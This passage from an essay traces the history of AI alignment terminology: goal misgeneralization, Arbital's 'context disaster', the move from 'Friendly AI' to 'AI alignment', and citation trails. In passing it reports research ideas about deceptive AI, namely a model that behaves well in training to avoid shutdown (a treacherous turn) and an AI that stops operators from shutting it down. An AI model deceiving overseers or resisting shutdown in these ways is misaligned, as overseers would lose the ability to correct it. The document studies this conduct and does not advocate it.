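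In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond agents trained by reward. They showed a language model ten examples of arithmetic with two unknown letters, in which it had to ask the user for each value before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", apparently because it had learned to ask at least one question before answering.

Shah and colleagues reserved "goal misgeneralization" for cases in which the training feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. Yudkowsky's smile-maximizing AI would not count, because its designers gave it the wrong goal and it pursues that goal faithfully. It is still a context disaster, since it behaves well until it becomes capable enough to do something terrible. The coin-collecting agent is an example of goal misgeneralization but not of a context disaster. Its reward was correct, and it failed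 in the test because the coin had moved, though the agent was no smarter than at the end of training.

The two ideas overlap where an AI's training leaves its goal ambiguous. Yudkowsky listed the case of an AI whose learned rule fits only the kinds of options it met in training. Misgeneralization can also produce a treacherous turn, as with the deceptive model Shah and colleagues described, which behaves perfectly in training to avoid being shut down.

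Neither paper cites *Context disaster*, the Arbital page that LessWrong now matches with "goal misgeneralization". Langosco and colleagues credit Rohin Shah with that name, which they adopted in place of their earlier "objective robustness failure". They trace public discussion of related concerns back to at least 2016, and one of their two sources for that year is Yudkowsky's Arbital page on optimization daemons. Shah and colleagues credit Langosco's and Hubinger's papers, so their citations lead back indirectly to the same page.

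That does not prove that the researchers reached the argument in *Context disaster* independently, since they could have heard it in conversation. But they would not have needed Arbital to think of it. The worry that good behaviour in testing may not last is common in machine learning, where researchers have long studied systems that fail on unfamiliar data.

The newer term was also easier to use in experiments. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on how it works inside, so nobody can tell from its behaviour alone. Langosco and colleagues only had to show that their agent was still competent and was going to the wrong place. This ease of use probably helped the newer term spread at least as much as Arbital's obscurity did.

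### How "AI alignment" replaced "Friendly AI"

Until late 2014, MIRI called the problem it worked on "Friendly AI". According to a participant in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used that name on October 23 but used "aligned AI" by November 20. MIRI published the agenda as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

The same participant recalled that Stuart Russell had suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. MIRI left out the word "value" because it did not want people to think that teaching an AI human values was the whole problem. But another participant had asked Russell in person, and Russell said he did not coin the term. Both reports could be accurate, since Russell might have recommended a term he had not invented.

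The researcher davidad gave a longer history in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. Russell used the phrase "the value alignment problem" in an essay in November 2014. Rob Bensinger of MIRI started using it, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and Christiano was using it by 2016, though he still preferred "AI control" for the problem of keeping AI systems from competently pursuing the wrong thing. By 2018 he had renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment*.

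In davidad's account, the name "alignment" spread quickly in 2018. Shah used it for a newsletter he started in April, and the Alignment Forum opened in July. Wikipedia's editors changed "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October.

Arbital had a small part in this change. MIRI's drafts had changed about four months before Yudkowsky began Arbital's top page in March 2015, and Arbital was slower than MIRI to drop the word "value". Arbital's index by editor has at least five titles that contain "value alignment", including a glossary and a list of researchers.

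Arbital's more distinctive contribution was Yudkowsky's broad definition of "AI alignment theory", which covered the whole research field, including the debate over how quickly an AI might become more capable. Christiano later used "AI alignment" more narrowly, to mean getting an AI to try to do what its users want.

In an online argument about which meaning came first, one participant cited Arbital's page. Christiano replied that the page was much later than other uses of the term. He then realized he had misread the date and agreed that the page predated his own usage. The mistake was easy to make, because Arbital did not show dates and the Wayback Machine had no copy of the page from before late 2017.

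Both meanings are still in use. A participant in the discussion of *Don't call it AI alignment* thought "AI alignment" was a good term for technical work on making AI turn out well, but complained that it conflicted with Russell's "value alignment" and Christiano's "intent alignment". For the larger task of getting humanity safely through the arrival of AGI, the participant was content with "AGI existential safety" until somebody found a better name.

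### What citations and word counts can show

The reference lists of the papers on learned goals give a rough idea of how quickly credit to Arbital faded. Hubinger and colleagues cited its page on daemons in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues cited the same page among about 60 references. Shah and colleagues cited 57 works, none from Arbital. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) then cited Shah's and Langosco's papers for the definition of goal misgeneralization.

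Researchers tend to cite the work they build on most directly, so a count of papers that cite Arbital would miss most of its indirect influence. It would also miss blog posts, where much of the early discussion took place. For example, Christiano's essay "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance" links the words "unlucky empirical situation" to Arbital's page on daemons. Searching the essay's text for "Arbital" or "daemon" would not find that link.

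Counting how often a term appears can overstate Arbital's influence. A search for "corrigibility" also finds work by researchers who took the word from MIRI's 2015 paper, and a search for "Goodhart" finds work by economists. The method works best for unusual phrases such as "nearest unblocked strategy", which two people are unlikely to invent separately.

Of the ten papers from 2025 and 2026 discussed above on flawed rewards and corrigible agents, three have "reward hacking" in their titles, two have "corrigibility", and none has "edge instantiation", "mild optimization" or "Goodhart's Curse". The sample is small and not random, and a paper can use a term without putting it in the title. But the result fits the other evidence that machine learning researchers kept some of Arbital's problems and gave them names from their own field.

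### Pages or conversations

The terms might have spread even if hardly anyone had read Arbital, because Yudkowsky and his colleagues also gave talks, wrote papers and argued with other researchers in person and online.

The term "pivotal act" is the best evidence for this explanation because, according to Raemon, it spread through MIRI's 2021 conversations, mostly among people who had never read Arbital's page.

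Some of the other terms entered the field through MIRI's papers. "Corrigibility" was in print before Arbital had any pages. When Langosco and colleagues mention an AI that might stop its operators from shutting it down, they cite MIRI's corrigibility paper and "The Off-Switch Game". Taylor and colleagues used "mild optimization", "conservative concepts" and "impact measures" as headings in MIRI's 2016 agenda for machine learning, so researchers could have learned those terms without visiting Arbital.

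Arbital's slow pages did not encourage browsing either. In 2025 the LessWrong team thought most of the writing had not been read as widely as it deserved.

If Arbital's terms spread mainly through conversation, ideas that people rarely discussed should have remained obscure. "Epistemic and instrumental efficiency" seems to be an example. In Arbital's sense, an agent is efficient if nobody can predict a mistake it will make, so someone who thinks they have found a better move for such an agent should suspect their own reasoning. The team's introduction to *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* calls this idea lesser known, and the person who later selected the list for promotion on LessWrong did not previously have the concept. That person is only one reader, but was well placed to have come across it.

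The page on optimization daemons offers the best evidence that Arbital's pages mattered. Taylor wrote posts about daemons, Christiano linked to the page, and Hubinger and colleagues cited it. A page can influence a field through only a few readers if they write widely read papers. But a citation shows only that the researchers knew the page. They may have first heard the idea elsewhere, since Taylor worked at MIRI, and Hubinger and colleagues thanked both Christiano and Bensinger for comments on drafts.

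People have also used the pages as evidence of what Yudkowsky had argued. After GPT-4 came out, one critic argued that it could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. The critic thought this weakened MIRI's case that human values are hard to identify, and cited Arbital to show that MIRI had expected the complexity of those values to be the main difficulty.
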